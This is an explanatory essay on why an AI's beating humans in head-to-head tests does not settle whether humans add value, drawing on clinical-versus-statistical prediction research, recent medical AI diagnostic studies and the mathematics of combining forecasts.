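# Why Outperforming Humans Head to Head Says Little About Whether Humans Add Value

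## The inference and what "adding value" means

Researchers have compared human judgement with mechanical judgement for about a century. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe what they believe was the earliest such study, from 1928. For each of 3,000 parolees, the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 background facts favoured success on parole, then compared the counts with the predictions of three prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. Most tests of AI systems against experts are still head-to-head comparisons like this one, in which the AI alone and people alone do the same task and researchers report which did better.

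A familiar argument is that if an AI scores higher than people, they have nothing to add to it, so an organisation that uses the AI can remove them and lose nothing.

People can add value to a system that outperforms them, just as a less accurate medical test can be worth running alongside a better one if it picks up cases the better one misses. Even where people do add something, whether to keep them depends on how much they add and what they cost.

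### Four questions

The argument runs together four questions that need different evidence:

- Who is more accurate when working alone?
- Do people hold useful information that the AI lacks?
- Does the actual working arrangement make use of that information?
- Is the gain worth its cost?

A head-to-head comparison answers only the question of who is better alone. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use a small model to show why it cannot settle whether people hold extra information. Suppose an outcome Y is the sum of two unrelated quantities and some noise:

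Y = X + U + noise.

The algorithm receives X only, so its best estimate is X. The expert perceives both X and U, but crudely, registering only whether each is positive or negative:

expert's estimate = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise.

If X is 3 and U is −2, the outcome (leaving noise aside) is 1. The algorithm estimates 3 and the expert estimates 0, so the expert is closer in this case. Over many cases, though, the algorithm can be much more accurate, and for some natural distributions it stays ahead even after a statistician applies the best linear rescaling to the expert's estimates. The expert's answers still carry the sign of U, which no algorithm working from X could recover. A different expert who reacts only to X also loses to the algorithm, but has nothing to add to it.

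In this model, U is private information, meaning something relevant that the human can perceive and the AI does not receive. The standard example is a doctor's conversation with a patient. Other differences can also make a weaker judge useful. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites earlier work that lists private information alongside different objectives, different models of the world and different output capabilities. According to that work, researchers should identify which of these is present before they expect a gain.

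Alur and colleagues treat having the information as a necessary condition for a gain, with success depending on whether someone can build the expertise into a working process. One such process lets the human override the AI by replacing its answer. Another uses an allocation rule, fixed in advance, that sends some cases to the AI and the rest to a person. Both can fail. Reviewers may accept the AI's wrong answers, a tendency called automation bias, or override its correct ones.

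Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that the usual measure of success in this field records only whether the team beat both of its members. A negligible improvement counts the same as a large one, however much effort, time, training and monitoring it took. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 cases and prevents five errors on balance. That is 200 reviews per error prevented, which might be worthwhile for cancer diagnoses but excessive for product tags. Ferrario and colleagues also mention reasons other than accuracy to keep people in a process, including fairness and institutional accountability.

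### Definitions

The human's added value is the performance of the AI with the human minus that of the AI alone, not counting the human's cost. Many studies use a different baseline. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) separates augmentation, where a human with AI does better than the human alone, from synergy, where the two together do better than either alone. Many papers call synergy "complementarity". If a doctor scores 80%, an AI 90% and the doctor using the AI 86%, the AI has augmented the doctor by six points, but the doctor's added value is minus four points.

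*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) measures synergy for each person as

team score − max(human's score, AI's score).

When the AI is stronger than the human, the maximum is the AI's score, so synergy and positive added value are the same. The paper also warns that averages can suggest synergy where there is none. Suppose an AI scores 70, and two stock planners working alone score 50 and 90. The weaker planner adopts the AI's advice and rises to 70, while the stronger ignores it and stays at 90. The average team now scores 80, against 70 for the average planner and 70 for the AI. But neither planner did better with the AI than the planner or the AI, whichever was stronger, would have done alone.

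Added value can be potential or realised. Potential added value is the gain from the best possible use of the human's judgement. It cannot be negative, because a worthless judgement can be ignored. Realised added value is the gain or loss from how that judgement is actually used, so it can be negative.

An AI can outperform a person and still do better by working with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models a person who takes advice from an AI, and identifies two thresholds in the AI's strength. Above the helping threshold, the AI is good enough to help the person. Above the replacement threshold, it is good enough to replace them, because their misuse of its advice does more harm than their contribution does good. Synergy is possible only if the helping threshold comes before the replacement threshold, and the gap between the two narrows as the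 overlap between human and AI grows. At the replacement threshold, the team and the AI alone perform equally well, and both outperform the unaided person. Just below it, therefore, the AI already outperforms the person, but the team still outperforms the AI.

### One thousand cases

Suppose an AI and a human judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right on 900 and the human on 800, so the AI wins by ten percentage points. In each case, both are right, both are wrong, only the AI is right, or only the human is right. The two scores do not determine how many cases fall into each group. The human may be right on none of the AI's 100 errors, all of them, or any number in between.

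| | Human right on none of the AI's errors | Errors independent | Human right on all of the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 800 | 720 | 700 |
| Only the AI right | 100 | 180 | 200 |
| Only the human right | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| **AI alone** | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| **Human alone** | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| **Perfect selection between the two answers** | 900 | 980 | 1,000 |
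| **Worst possible selection** | 800 | 720 | 700 |

The columns differ in error correlation, which is how strongly the human and the AI tend to err on the same cases. If their errors are independent, the human is right on 80% of the AI's mistakes, the same rate as on all other cases, which gives 80 cases. If the human fails wherever the AI fails, the number is zero.

If c is the number of cases where only the human is right, then only the AI is right in c + 100 cases, because its score is 100 higher. A head-to-head comparison measures the difference between these two numbers, which is 100 whatever c is. Choosing between the two answers in each case could add at most c correct answers to the AI's score.

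Perfect selection is a ceiling, and a generous one. It assumes a chooser who somehow picks the right answer every time the two disagree. Put a tossed coin in the human's place. The coin will be right on about 50 of the AI's 100 errors, so perfect selection between the AI and the coin would score about 950, although the coin holds no information at all. The potential added value of a real judge therefore lies somewhere between zero and c, depending on whether anything marks out the cases where the judge is right and the AI wrong. In the independent column the two disagree 260 times and the AI is right in 180 of those. A chooser with no further clue should side with the AI every time, and gains nothing. (The exact conditions under which an override pays belong with yes-or-no decisions, below.)

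The bottom row matters just as much, because the more chances the human has to correct the AI's mistakes, the more chances there are to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Settling each disagreement by coin toss gives an expected 850 correct answers in all three columns, 50 fewer than the AI gets alone.

Real data also show that similar head-to-head scores can hide large differences in how often humans are right when the AI is wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the joint counts for seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, received an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Two of the studies, both with simulated AI systems, had similar scores. For knee lesions on MRI scans, the AI scored 80% and the radiologists 76%. For inflammatory lesions in the small bowel, the AI scored 81% and the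 clinicians 78%. But the counts imply that the radiologists' first diagnoses were right on 73% of the AI's errors, while the bowel clinicians' were right on only 46%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the human or the AI had it would have scored about 95% on the knee lesions and 90% on the bowel lesions.

Neither group achieved any of this potential gain. Their final decisions scored 77% and 80%, both below the AI alone. In the knee study, the radiologists' first diagnosis differed from the AI's answer 507 times. They stuck to their own answer in 440 of those cases and were wrong in 238 of the 440. Campagner and colleagues present these studies as illustrations rather than controlled tests, so the studies show that a gap between potential and realised value can arise among practising clinicians, but not how large it usually is.

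### Meehl, Sawyer and the broken leg

The modern debate starts with the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction, having a clinician think them over or having a formula combine them. Grove and Meehl count about 20 comparative studies at the time, and the formula did at least as well as the clinician in all of them. Their later review covers 136 studies. The formula was clearly ahead in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinician was ahead in eight. The formula never had more data than the clinician, and in most studies it had less.

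Meehl also supplied the best-known exception. A formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are so rare, and the observer is clearly right to overrule it. "Broken leg" is now the standard name for a case where a person correctly spots an algorithm's error. These cases are in the row of the table above where only the human is right.

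In *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical* (1966), the psychologist Jack Sawyer drew a further distinction between collecting data and combining it. A person may be good at one and poor at the other. For example, an interviewer may notice that an applicant is evasive but weigh that observation badly against the applicant's test scores. Sawyer proposed that the interviewer record the observation as a rating and let a formula do the weighing. Lewis Goldberg argued similarly in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) that people should find new cues and devise better ways to combine them, but leave the combining itself to the formula.

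Most of Meehl's comparisons tested whether people or formulas were better at combining data, and the formulas did as well or better. That is a good reason to stop asking people for the final judgment, but a much weaker reason to stop asking them what they noticed.

### The opposite inference

People sometimes know things that the AI does not, but they have a poor record of using such knowledge well. Defenders of human judgement often infer from the knowledge alone that keeping people in the process must help. That inference is no better supported than the one it opposes.

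A 1943 study by Sarbin, which Grove and Meehl recount, is a good test because the people had much more information than the equation they were compared with. College counsellors and the equation both predicted first-year students' grades. The equation used only an aptitude test score and high-school grades. The counsellors had both of these, plus interview notes, personality and interest inventories, further test scores, an eight-page form completed by the student, and an interview of their own. They roughly matched the equation for women and did worse than it for men. The extra material may have held something useful, but it did not make the counsellors' predictions more accurate than the equation's.

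The clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected show the same pattern. In all four where the AI clearly outperformed the clinicians, the clinicians had some correct answers that the AI had missed, but their final decisions still scored below the AI alone. Theory does not guarantee a benefit from collaboration either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how a human's and a model's errors must be correlated for collaboration to outperform both, and finds this condition demanding. Current models did not naturally meet it on a range of real forecasting benchmarks.

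Grove and Meehl were impatient with colleagues who said they used both methods and saw no conflict between them. They replied that anyone making a decision from a file of facts must still choose how to combine them. A parole board that uses both methods still needs a rule for cases where the formula predicts success and the psychiatrist predicts failure, and whether the psychiatrist adds anything depends on that rule.

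## Head-to-head tests: what they measure and what they leave out

Burgess compared one simple formula with three psychiatrists. The prominent comparisons of the past two years are larger and more careful, and most match a language model against doctors. The doctors have usually lost, sometimes by a wide margin.

### What the contests found

AMIE is a Google language model that interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scripted scenarios. An actor played each patient twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. After each consultation, AMIE or the physician submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and three specialists marked it blind. AMIE's lists contained the correct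 diagnosis significantly more often, whether the specialists counted only the top entry or the top ten. The specialists also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures of quality, and the actors did so on 25 of 26.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who keeps the list of likely diagnoses and one who argues against the leading theory. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate model holds the full case file and reveals findings only on request. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly at about $2,400 per case, and a version that spent about $7,200 per case reached 85.5%. The 21 generalist physicians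 averaged 19.9% at about $3,000 per case, and the best reached 41%. The physicians saw only the newest 56 cases, but that does not explain the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. A peer-reviewed version with two sets of cases also favoured MAI-DxO and also relied on simulations, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

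*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard-led study, used real patients as well as written cases. It first gave OpenAI's o1-preview model five sets of written cases, several of which clinicians had attempted in earlier studies. One set had five cases, each with a series of questions about how to manage the patient. The model's median score per case was 89%, against 34% for physicians with conventional resources. The full o1 model and two attending physicians then read the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Each read the same record at three stages and listed up to five diagnoses each time, and two other physicians graded the lists blind. The table gives the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it. Its description of the records comes from the study's first version,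 *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024).

| Stage | What the record held | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Nurse's note, vital signs, presumptive diagnosis | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | History, examination, scans, lab results, the doctor's reasoning | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
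| Admission | Admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

AI has also outperformed physicians in later medical tests. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* reports that MIRA, an AI agent that works inside electronic health records, reached nearly 88% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 78% for a panel of physicians.

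Outside medicine, the broadest comparison is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which takes its tasks from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience. Of these tasks, 220 are public. In October 2025, the best models' finished work was approaching the professionals' in quality. Scores had been rising roughly linearly, so later models can probably do better.

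These results are strong for the tasks tested. AMIE can conduct a text consultation and diagnose from it better than a primary care physician can. MAI-DxO can choose its own questions and tests, and it far outperforms a lone generalist on rare and difficult diseases. The emergency study extends the finding to unedited hospital records, where the AI had a clear lead at triage, the stage with the least information. GDPval suggests that AI can also come close to matching experts outside medicine. If a hospital had to choose between one of these systems alone and a physician alone for exactly the task tested, it would have good reason to choose the AI.

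### Nobody worked with the AI

In the three medical studies, no physician worked with the AI under test. Tu and colleagues leave AMIE's use as an assistant to future research. A newer AMIE trial, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), began with a six-arm pilot that tested AMIE and physicians separately, each by video, audio and text.

Brodeur and colleagues do report some scores for physicians with AI help, taken from earlier studies. But those physicians used GPT-4, an older model, so their scores cannot show what a physician would achieve with o1-preview. GDPval includes an analysis of AI under human oversight, but it compares the cost and speed of that arrangement with those of an unaided expert. To measure the value the expert adds, it would have to compare the arrangement with the unaided AI.

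Other designs include a combined arm (see "Experiments with people alone, AI alone and both together"), but what they show still depends on what the combination is compared with. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) cites a study in which AMIE's help improved general cardiologists' management in 64% of cases and worsened it in 3%. This is evidence that cardiologists do better with AMIE than without it (augmentation), but it doesn't show whether the two together do better than either alone (synergy).

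Without a combined arm, researchers could still learn something by counting the cases in which only the human was right. The emergency percentages are not enough to calculate that number. At triage, o1's list was good enough in 51 of the 76 cases and Physician 1's in 42. Always picking the better of the two lists would have succeeded in anywhere from 51 to 76 cases, depending on how much their failures overlapped.

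The same paper shows how informative a case-by-case tally can be, though its tally compares two AI models. On 70 journal cases, o1-preview gave the correct or a very close diagnosis 88.6% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 72.9% of the time. The two performed equally well on 48 cases, o1-preview did better on 17, and GPT-4 did better on five. A similar tally of o1 against each emergency physician would have required no new data, because the graders had already scored every list.

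It would also help to know which kinds of patients the AI gets wrong. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the emergency study does not analyze this. The errors could be concentrated among elderly patients, people who do not speak English or people with unusual symptoms. If they were, and if physicians did better with those patients, a hospital could make a rule to send those patients to a physician, but it would have no basis for such a rule if the errors were random.

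### Doctors without their usual tools

Nori and colleagues told their physicians not to use search engines, language models or other outside sources of medical information, because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But a doctor with a baffling case would normally look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. All 21 physicians were generalists, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They scored 19.9%, working largely from memory on cases that the journal had chosen for their difficulty.

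Nori and colleagues ask whether a diagnostic AI should be compared with a single physician or a whole hospital team. The choice would probably change the size of the performance gap, and could also change how the AI's errors overlap with the humans'. If the AI misses a rare blood disorder, a generalist working from memory may be little help, but a haematologist might recognise it at once.

The physicians compared with AMIE had a different handicap, because they had to consult by text chat, which is unfamiliar to them and removes the patient's voice and appearance. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been unfair to the clinicians. The main stage of the video trial addresses the problem by letting both the physicians and one version of AMIE see and hear the patient in 100 scenarios.

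### Human work inside the AI's score

A fair head-to-head test gives both sides the same inputs, which removes any information that only the human has. In the model that Alur and colleagues use, this means deleting U, the quantity that only the expert perceives. The two physicians in the emergency study, for example, had never met the patients and worked from records written by the nurses and doctors who had.

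Those records contained a lot of medical judgement. Even at triage, o1 received the nurse's presumptive diagnosis. By admission it also had the emergency doctor's reasoning and the admitting team's assessment and plan, and it succeeded in 11 more of the 76 cases than at triage. Some of that improvement must come from scans and lab results and some from the doctors' thinking, but the study cannot separate the two. "AI alone" here means an AI using the judgement of a nurse, an emergency doctor and an admitting team. The result is therefore very weak evidence for removing the people who wrote the chart, although it is good evidence against paying another physician to read it for a second opinion.

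Teaching cases have had even more preparation. Brodeur and colleagues warn that medical benchmarks rely on clinicians to select and "clean up" the cases, which may exaggerate how well an AI would do with messier data. MAI-DxO has to request information, but the answers come in clinical language from a file that experts compiled. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when given more context, but in an office somebody has to know which context matters and supply it.

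In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how chatbots can perform when lay people provide the input. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in everyday language and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers first gave the full text of each scenario to three chatbots, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. On average, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%.

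Then 1,298 members of the British public responded to the same scenarios as though they were at home. Three groups each used one of the chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. In every chatbot group, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was better at naming conditions and about as good at choosing what to do.

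Information was lost in both directions between users and chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when given the full text. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then had trouble telling good suggestions from bad. About 34% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, and the users' final answers were only slightly better, at 39%.

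The chatbots could therefore never have matched their 94.9% score with a patient at home, because someone has to describe the symptoms first. In the emergency study, trained staff had already described them.

One objection is that the participants were relaying scripted symptoms, not their own, although the University of Oxford's (2026) announcement of the study described risks to "real users seeking help with their own medical symptoms". A person with a real headache knows how bad it is, can answer a follow-up question the script does not cover, and has more at stake than a participant paid £2.25. Bean and colleagues note that their design leaves out the urgency and stress of real illness.

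The objection is fair, but it does not show that real patients would do better. The participants were given a clear written account of the symptoms, whereas patients have to notice their symptoms and describe them. The age of the chatbots is a bigger reason for caution about the numbers. The experiment ran in 2024 with general-purpose models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but leave open whether real users would benefit. The study is better evidence that performance can fall sharply when chatbots go from written cases to conversations with users than of how large the drop would be today.

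AMIE is evidence on the other side, because Google built it to conduct the interview itself. Tu and colleagues checked whether its advantage came from asking better questions or from making better use of the answers. They had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. It did about as well as it had from its own consultations, and better than the physicians in both cases. In Sawyer's terms, AMIE was about as good as the physicians at collecting data and better at combining it.

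The specialists rated AMIE's interviewing well above the physicians'. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they rated AMIE favourably in 97% of cases for drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50% for the physicians. For reviewing other symptoms, the ratings were 88% and 35%, and for taking the medical history, 85% and 50%. (The figures come from a *JAMA* essay that uses them to argue for autonomous care, an argument that belongs under "Decisions to remove human review".) An AI can evidently do some of the questioning that Bean's participants needed and did not get. If a test's inputs depend on human work, that is a reason to check whether the AI can do that work too.

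However, AMIE's patients were unusually easy to interview because the actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, who know which symptoms a clinician wants to hear about. In separate simulations, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had low English literacy. In the transcript test, AMIE worked from its own interview or the physician's, never both. The test therefore could not show whether the physician had learned something AMIE had missed, which is possible even if the two interviews were equally useful on average.

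The interviewing results may not carry over to other specialties either. Tu and colleagues left out psychiatry, where *MentalHospital* (2026) found that clinicians still did better than models in simulated encounters. Human experts outscored the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 37 percentage points on objective measures of competence. They also got higher ratings than the best language models for professional interviewing (4.25 against 3.72), although the models expressed more empathy.

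### One part of the job

Doctors do more than list diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions are often less about naming the disease than about how urgently a patient needs care, where the patient should go next and what to do immediately. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, another of the experts at the Science Media Centre, objected to a press release that described the model as outperforming doctors in "emergency room decisions". The physicians in the comparison had written second opinions from a chart, without making any such decisions, examining anyone or taking responsibility for what happened next.

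The choice of patients narrows the task further. Every patient in the MAI-DxO cases had a real disease, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people. Only ten of AMIE's 159 scenarios were designed mainly around patients with no new cause for concern. AMIE seemed to keep its lead in those ten, but they were too few for a reliable comparison. In primary care, assessing patients mostly means ruling disease out.

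Suppose 1,000 people visit a clinic and 100 of them have a serious disease. An AI that flags 80% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones would flag 80 sick people and 90 healthy people. A physician who could examine the flagged patients and tell which were sick might add a great deal of value, but a test that included only sick patients could not measure that value.

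## Combining two numerical estimates

How much a weaker judge can add is easiest to calculate when the AI and the human each give a number and a fixed rule combines the two. In the teaching notes *Combination of Forecasts*, a company has two sales forecasts, one from an econometric model and one from its regional sales managers. If the model is more accurate, the company can use it alone or take an average that gives the managers' forecast less weight. Bates and Granger (1969) worked out the best weights in *The Combination of Forecasts*. They tried the method on two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error (the average of the squared errors) than either set.

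### The best weight

Assume that neither forecaster is biased, so that each one's errors average out to zero. The AI's errors have standard deviation a, the human's have standard deviation h, and the correlation between them is r. If the human's estimate gets weight w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

V = (1 − w)²a² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)rah.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w(a² + h² − 2rah) = a² − rah, so the best weight on the human is

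w* = (a² − rah) / (a² + h² − 2rah).

Putting this weight back into the first formula gives the lowest variance that a weighted average can reach:

V* = a²h²(1 − r²) / (a² + h² − 2rah).

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two estimates. The numerator measures how much that gap and the correction the AI's estimate needs vary together. The weight is positive if the human tends to be above the AI when the AI is too low and below it when the AI is too high. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* makes the same point geometrically, explaining that averaging can remove only the part of the AI's error that lies along the line of human-AI disagreement.

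Compared with the AI alone, the best weight reduces the error variance by

a² − V* = (a² − rah)² / (a² + h² − 2rah).

This is a square divided by a variance, so it is never negative. It is zero only when r = a/h.

### A human with twice the error

Let a = 1 and h = 2. The AI's error variance is 1 and the human's is 4, so the AI would easily win a head-to-head comparison. The table shows the results of combining the two estimates.

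| Error correlation r | Best weight on the human | Error variance with the best weight | Error variance with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

Suppose the AI forecasts sales of 100 and the human forecasts 103. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best estimate is 100.6. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best estimate is 100, and the human's forecast makes no difference. If the correlation is 0.8, the best estimate is 99, which is further from the human's forecast than the AI's forecast is.

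The negative weight makes sense because the human tends to err in the same direction as the AI, but by more. At a correlation of 0.8, the human's error is on average 1.6 times the AI's. A human forecast well above the AI's therefore suggests that the AI's forecast is too high. If the human's error were always double the AI's, the gap between the two forecasts would equal the AI's error, and subtracting that gap from the AI's forecast would give the true value.

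This is potential added value in the strict sense, but an organisation would struggle to realise it. Reviewers who learned that their employer moved its estimates away from their answers would probably start giving different answers. Many methods rule out negative weights, so a human whose error correlation is a/h or higher gets a weight of zero.

The last column shows how the same person can help or harm depending on the weighting. For any weight w,

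V = V* + (variance of the gap) × (w − w*)².

The combination therefore outperforms the AI as long as the weight on the human is between zero and twice the best weight. With unrelated errors, the best weight is 0.2, so the range is 0 to 0.4. Using the best weight lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.8, but a plain average gives the human a weight of 0.5 and raises the variance to 1.25.

### When the human adds nothing

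Only one exact correlation makes the human useless, but that correlation can arise naturally. Suppose the human's estimate is the AI's estimate plus unrelated noise. The covariance of their errors is then a², so the correlation is a²/(ah) = a/h. The same correlation arises when the AI already makes the best possible use of everything the human knows, because the human's departures from the AI's estimate are then unrelated to the AI's errors. *Pooling of Forecasts* (Hendry and Clements, 2002) starts from this case. It shows that if a forecast is the correct average outcome given all the available information, mixing in another forecast based on the same information can't improve it.

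Forecasters say that one forecast encompasses a second if the best combination of the two puts zero weight on the second. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, traces the idea to work in the early 1970s by Nelson and by Granger and Newbold. Granger and Newbold argued that an econometric model should both beat a simple extrapolation of past values and encompass it, because the model could draw on information the extrapolation lacked. An AI that outperforms people has met the first standard, but we can call averaging in their estimates pointless only if the AI's estimates also encompass them.

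To test for encompassing, a statistician regresses the AI's error in past cases on the gap between the two estimates and checks whether the slope differs from zero (see "What past decisions reveal" for tests of this kind on real records). With several forecasters, Costantini, Gunter and Kunst (2014) regress each one's error on its gaps with all the others in *Forecast combinations in a DSGE-VAR lab*. They count a forecast as encompassing its rivals when the test finds no significant relationship, but the test may simply have had too few cases to detect one.

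Even if the true weight on the human's estimate is zero, that rules out only averaging it in at the same weight every time. A person whose estimates add only noise in ordinary cases may still notice when an unusual fact makes the model's prediction wrong, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular cinema-goer at home.

Averaging can also waste some of the information that only one side has. Clements describes Granger's argument about forecasters who share some information and each have some of their own. Suppose the shared information points to sales of 100, the AI's extra data add 6, and the human's extra knowledge subtracts 4. The AI forecasts 106 and the human 96. Their average is 101 because averaging halves the effect of what each knows separately, but someone with all the information would forecast 102. This supports Sawyer's proposal to record what people notice and feed it into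 the formula, instead of asking them for a separate forecast.

### Offsetting biases

The formula assumes unbiased forecasts. If they are biased, a second forecaster can look more useful than they are. Clements illustrates this with an example from Bates and Granger's paper, in which two models forecast an output index for the gas, electricity and water sector for each year from 1950 to 1965. One model assumed a straight-line trend and the other exponential growth. The straight-line model did much worse, with squared errors totalling 263.3 against 84.4. Yet combining the two forecasts, with a weight of 0.16 on the straight-line model, reduced the total to 78.8.

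The combination did better largely because the two models had opposite biases. The exponential model tended to forecast too high, while the straight-line model forecast far too low in the 1960s. When each forecast was adjusted by the model's average past error, the exponential model alone had a total of 77.0, better than the original combination. No weighted average of the adjusted forecasts with positive weights on both models could improve on it. The best weight on the straight-line model was −0.22, which lowered the total to 72.6, but that weight was calculated in hindsight from the errors in all 16 years.

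If an AI's sales forecasts run high, a manager who always lowers them by 5% adds value, but only until someone programs the same reduction. An organisation should therefore correct the AI's known biases and check how much of the manager's improvement remains before concluding that the manager has private information.

### Why averaging seems to guarantee a gain

Averaging has a reputation for always helping. Much of that reputation rests on an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, known as the ambiguity decomposition:

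squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of the members.

The spread is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and their mean. For two estimates with errors x and z, the identity is simple algebra:

((x + z)/2)² = (x² + z²)/2 − ((x − z)/2)².

Suppose the true value is 100, the AI estimates 101 and the human estimates 96. Their squared errors are 1 and 16, which average 8.5. Each estimate is 2.5 away from their mean of 98.5, so the spread is 6.25. The squared error of the mean is 8.5 − 6.25 = 2.25.

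Because the spread cannot be negative, the squared error of the averaged estimate is never larger than the average of the two forecasters' squared errors. This guarantee helps someone who doesn't know which forecaster is better and would otherwise pick one at random, but an organisation that already knows the AI is better could still do worse by averaging than by using the AI alone. In the example, the averaged estimate's squared error of 2.25 is far below the forecasters' average of 8.5 but still more than twice the AI's. Averaging beats the AI only if the spread is larger than half the difference between the human's squared error and the AI's. For the forecasters in the table, with unrelated errors, the spread is 1.25 and half the difference is 1.5, so the plain average does worse than the AI.

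More disagreement is not always better, either. Adding noise of variance s² to the human's estimates would increase the spread by s²/4 but the average member error by s²/2, making the combined estimate less accurate. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, complain that people often mistakenly cite Krogh and Vedelsby's result as the reason all combinations of models work. The original result applies only to squared error and averaging. Wood and colleagues prove similar results for several other measures of error, each with its own way of combining estimates. But when answers are simply right or wrong, disagreement can help or harm, depending on what the correct answers are.

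Disagreement is most useful among forecasters of similar accuracy. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, had five AI models estimate probabilities for 113 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. They scored 101 teams of five forecasts, each with a different mix of the models, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Grok 4 ranked third by itself, but leaving it out of the best team lowered the score by about 1.7 points, more than leaving out any other model. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the remaining models could largely replace either one.

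Forecasters can therefore rank differently on individual accuracy than on contribution to a team. But the five models' individual scores were within a few points of each other, so the experiment does not show that a much weaker forecaster would help. Aitchison and colleagues also used the same questions to choose the best team and to score it, and they treat the exact sizes of the contributions as only indicative.

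### Estimating the weight

Nobody knows a, h and r in advance. Someone has to estimate them from past cases where the AI and the human both gave an estimate and the outcome is known. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show what this costs. If mistakes in the weight are unrelated to the forecasts, they increase the variance of the combined error by

(variance of the estimated weight) × (variance of the gap).

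The combination may then do worse than a plain average, or even worse than one of the original forecasts.

Error in estimating the weight matters most when the human has little to add. If a statistician estimates the weight by least squares from n past cases with normally distributed errors, this adds V*/(n − 2) to the variance. For the forecasters in the table, if their errors are uncorrelated, the combination matches the AI on average with six past cases and beats it with more. If the correlation is 0.4, the best weight is only 0.06 and lowers the variance from 1 to 0.988, so the combination needs 86 cases to match the AI.

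Plain averages often do better than weights that should in theory be superior. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, call this the "forecast combination puzzle". Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, tested it on professional forecasts of US economic growth. For 9,015 groups of three forecasters, Elliott estimated the best weights from the first two thirds of their shared record and applied them to the rest. The plain average did better in about 64% of the groups. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers an explanation: two sets of weights must differ widely before their accuracy differs meaningfully, so random variation can easily hide the benefit of the better set.

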